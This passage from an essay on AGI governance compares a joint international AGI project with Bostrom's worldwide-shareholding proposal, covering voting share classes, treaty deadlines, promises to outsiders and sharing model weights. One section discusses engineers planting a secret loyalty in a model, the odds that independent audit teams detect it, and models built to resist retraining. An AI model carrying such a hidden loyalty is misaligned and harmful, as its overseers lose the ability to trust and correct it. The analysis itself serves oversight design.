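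Most powerful people still need others. Companies need customers, politicians need voters, and scientists need colleagues who will check their work. A project with superintelligence might be able to do without all of them, which would remove the pressures that normally limit people's behaviour. Even if the insiders governed well, everyone else would depend on them to keep doing so.

The leaders of a joint project could become self-appointed guardians, but so could the heads of AI companies, so this risk isn't an argument for leaving AGI to the companies. Elections would at least replace some of the joint project's board members, and the governments would disagree with one another. The permanent staff and the contracted company are a bigger worry, because they would understand the system far better than ministers who served for a few years. The founders could limit the terms of the staff and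 the company, and bar anyone who helped train the AGI from judging whether it was safe to hand over.

### What shareholders can and cannot control

Nick Bostrom's *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes worldwide shareholding, which would spread authority without a new international body. Bostrom considers one version with a single favoured company, AGI Corp, and another with several competing companies, and takes no position on which would be better. He intends the arrangement for the period before full superintelligence, after which he expects governance to need rethinking.

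Shareholders would receive part of the profits and could vote, which in most companies means electing directors and approving major changes such as mergers. They could press the directors to turn down a profitable but dangerous product. Bostrom thinks they would care about more than money because AGI would affect them in many other ways. Important investors would also have a reason to oppose a government that tried to seize the company. Bostrom hopes this would apply to rich and influential people in China as well as America, and make both countries a little less desperate to race.

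The number of votes a share carries depends on its class. In Bostrom's illustration, an ordinary share carries one vote, a second class carries ten and a third carries a thousand. The company could restrict the second and third classes to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI, and could give the third to founders and other key parties. If there were 1 billion ordinary shares, 100 million of the second class and 10 million of the third, holders of the third class would own less than 1 per cent of the company but have 83 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread and gives these numbers only as an example, but the founders of several technology companies already keep control through shares with extra votes.

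Shareholders wouldn't hold the weights or decide what the AI did from day to day. The host government could stop the company from training or selling a model, vet its staff and limit exports, whatever the shareholders wanted. Other governments could regulate AI products in their own markets. They could perhaps sue the company in American courts if it had a legal duty to benefit the public and neglected it. As a last resort they could seize data centres on their territory. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow during an intelligence explosion, so that much would depend on the particular people in charge. Shareholders usually meet once a year, so they would be slower still.

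Bostrom argues that share ownership would be more equal than an American government project. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership around the world, and 0.96 for a project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else. By the same method, a project that belonged equally to everyone in MacAskill's nine founding countries would score about 0.91, which makes it about as equal as share ownership. The reserve for other countries would make the joint project more equal, while the unequal division of votes and profits among the founders would make it less equal.

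The comparison is a better measure of ownership than of authority. According to Bostrom, three large asset managers cast about a quarter of the shareholder votes in S&P 500 companies, although he points out that elected politicians also act on behalf of many other people. People in poor countries would have very little influence through shares. Their governments or charities could buy shares for them, but would have to use money needed for other things.

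A commenter objected that the proposal would make founders and early investors immensely rich for work the commenter thought had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom answered that governments could tax the largest fortunes more heavily, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on incomes above a trillion dollars, as long as the tax didn't amount to confiscation. Such a tax would reduce the windfall but wouldn't change the founders' special votes.

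Bostrom's best argument for shares is legal. Congress can pass a law that overrides an earlier treaty, leaving the other countries with no remedy in American courts. But the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners, including foreign ones, when it takes their property. So a Japanese pension fund with shares in an American company might have a stronger claim than the Japanese government would have under a treaty.

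But the fund's claim is to money. If the United States took over the company during a crisis, the fund might be paid in full but lose its vote when that vote mattered most. Shareholding could therefore spread AGI's profits quite reliably while leaving authority with the host government and whoever held the most powerful shares.

### Interim rules with a deadline

The interim rules in the Forethought draft would expire no more than five years after AGI arrives. MacAskill and Hadshar think that designing a government for a world with superintelligence is very hard, and that people will do it better after more thought and with AI's help. A deadline also gives weaker members a date when they can ask for more.

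The deadline may come too late. A system that was brilliant at AI research but bad at building houses wouldn't meet the draft's demanding definition of AGI, even if it had already started an intelligence explosion, so the five years might not begin until the project was far stronger than its members. By then it might have its own supply of chips, so the Dutch and Japanese governments would have little left to withhold.

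Relying on the project's AI for advice could also be a problem. Each government would probably use the project's models, because no others would be as good. If the American majority had written most of the models' instructions, Germany would be negotiating with the United States using advice from a system that mainly followed American instructions. Even if the system were neutral, the weaker side might not believe that it was.

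The draft treaty also doesn't explain what would happen if the deadline passed without agreement. If the old rules continued, the country they favoured could wait. If they lapsed, the members would have no rules, but the company would still have the weights. A better treaty would set a default that the favoured country disliked. For example, the American share of votes might fall automatically to 40 per cent, the cap that Intelsat eventually adopted, unless two-thirds of the founders agreed on something else. The members could also start talks when AI began to do most AI research, while the partners still had chips and machines to bargain with.

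Even an automatic rule needs someone to carry it out. A government that ignored its own constitution could also ignore a treaty. The partners could then respond only with what they physically controlled, such as their data centres, the shut-off switches or their parts of the key to the weights. These controls would be most useful before the project finished a model that could operate without them.

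### Limits on what the AI will do

A rule in the model specification could work without outside enforcement because the AI itself would refuse to break it. Katzke and Futerman compare this to soldiers refusing illegal orders. A superintelligence would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. The draft treaty's rule against loyalty to any one country or person is one such principle.

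Only this remedy could keep working after the project became stronger than all its members, but it depends on members being able to check it. A written specification doesn't prove that the model follows it or that no engineer has added a secret loyalty. Several teams from different countries could each search for such a loyalty. If each team had a 60 per cent chance of finding it, one team would miss it 40 per cent of the time, while three independent teams would all miss it about 6 per cent of the time. Teams that used the same methods would tend to miss the same things, so the founders would do better to hire some teams from outside the project.

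The loyalty rule would also have to survive retraining. The draft treaty would require models that nobody could realistically modify to be unsafe, so a government that seized the weights could not train the rule out of them. Nobody has yet shown how to build a model that resists such changes when a capable opponent holds its weights. The AI would also help build its successors, so each new generation would need the same checks, perhaps every few weeks during an intelligence explosion.

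The members might regret limits that held perfectly. An AI that refused an order to attack a peaceful neighbour might also refuse to defend one, and a badly worded rule that nobody could change would govern everyone. If the board could change the rules, whoever controlled the board could weaken them. A reasonable compromise would let the members correct a rule only after a long delay and with votes from countries outside the leading bloc. That would prevent a sudden seizure of power, but mistakes would stay in place for longer.

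### Promises to outsiders

Countries outside the project would have the least power to make its members keep their word. At first, the members of Intelsat for AGI would have a good reason to keep their promises, since frightened governments might steal the project's weights or attack it. That reason would weaken as the project became better able to defend itself.

In Bostrom's examples of broken American promises, the government broke its promise after the thing it had promised became more valuable. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would continue to cooperate fully on atomic energy after the war unless both decided to stop. Once the bomb worked, Congress passed the McMahon Act of 1946, which cut Britain off from technology it had helped to develop. In 1868 a treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but the US Army seized them in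 1876 and 1877 after prospectors found gold. The Supreme Court awarded compensation in 1980, and the Sioux have refused it because they want the land. The government would probably break a promise to share AGI for the same reason, and much sooner.

Outsiders would be safer if they received benefits they could keep. The project could pay them their share each year instead of promising a larger one later, and could sell them chips while they were still obeying the training ban. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a stronger rule, under which a leading company would have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best model. Effective computation includes gains from better algorithms as well as from more chips. If this total grew tenfold a year, buyers would be about a year behind. In MacAskill's example of an intelligence explosion, in which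 algorithmic efficiency improves 100,000-fold in a year, they would be only about ten weeks behind.

A joint project could offer copies of its recent models to countries in good standing. Brazil or India could then run a model on its own computers, test the project's claims against it and defend its own networks, whatever the board decided. But thieves could steal the copies, or the countries could retrain them for purposes the project had forbidden. The copies would protect outsiders because the project couldn't take them back, and every country that held one would add to the risk that the founders had created the monopoly to avoid.
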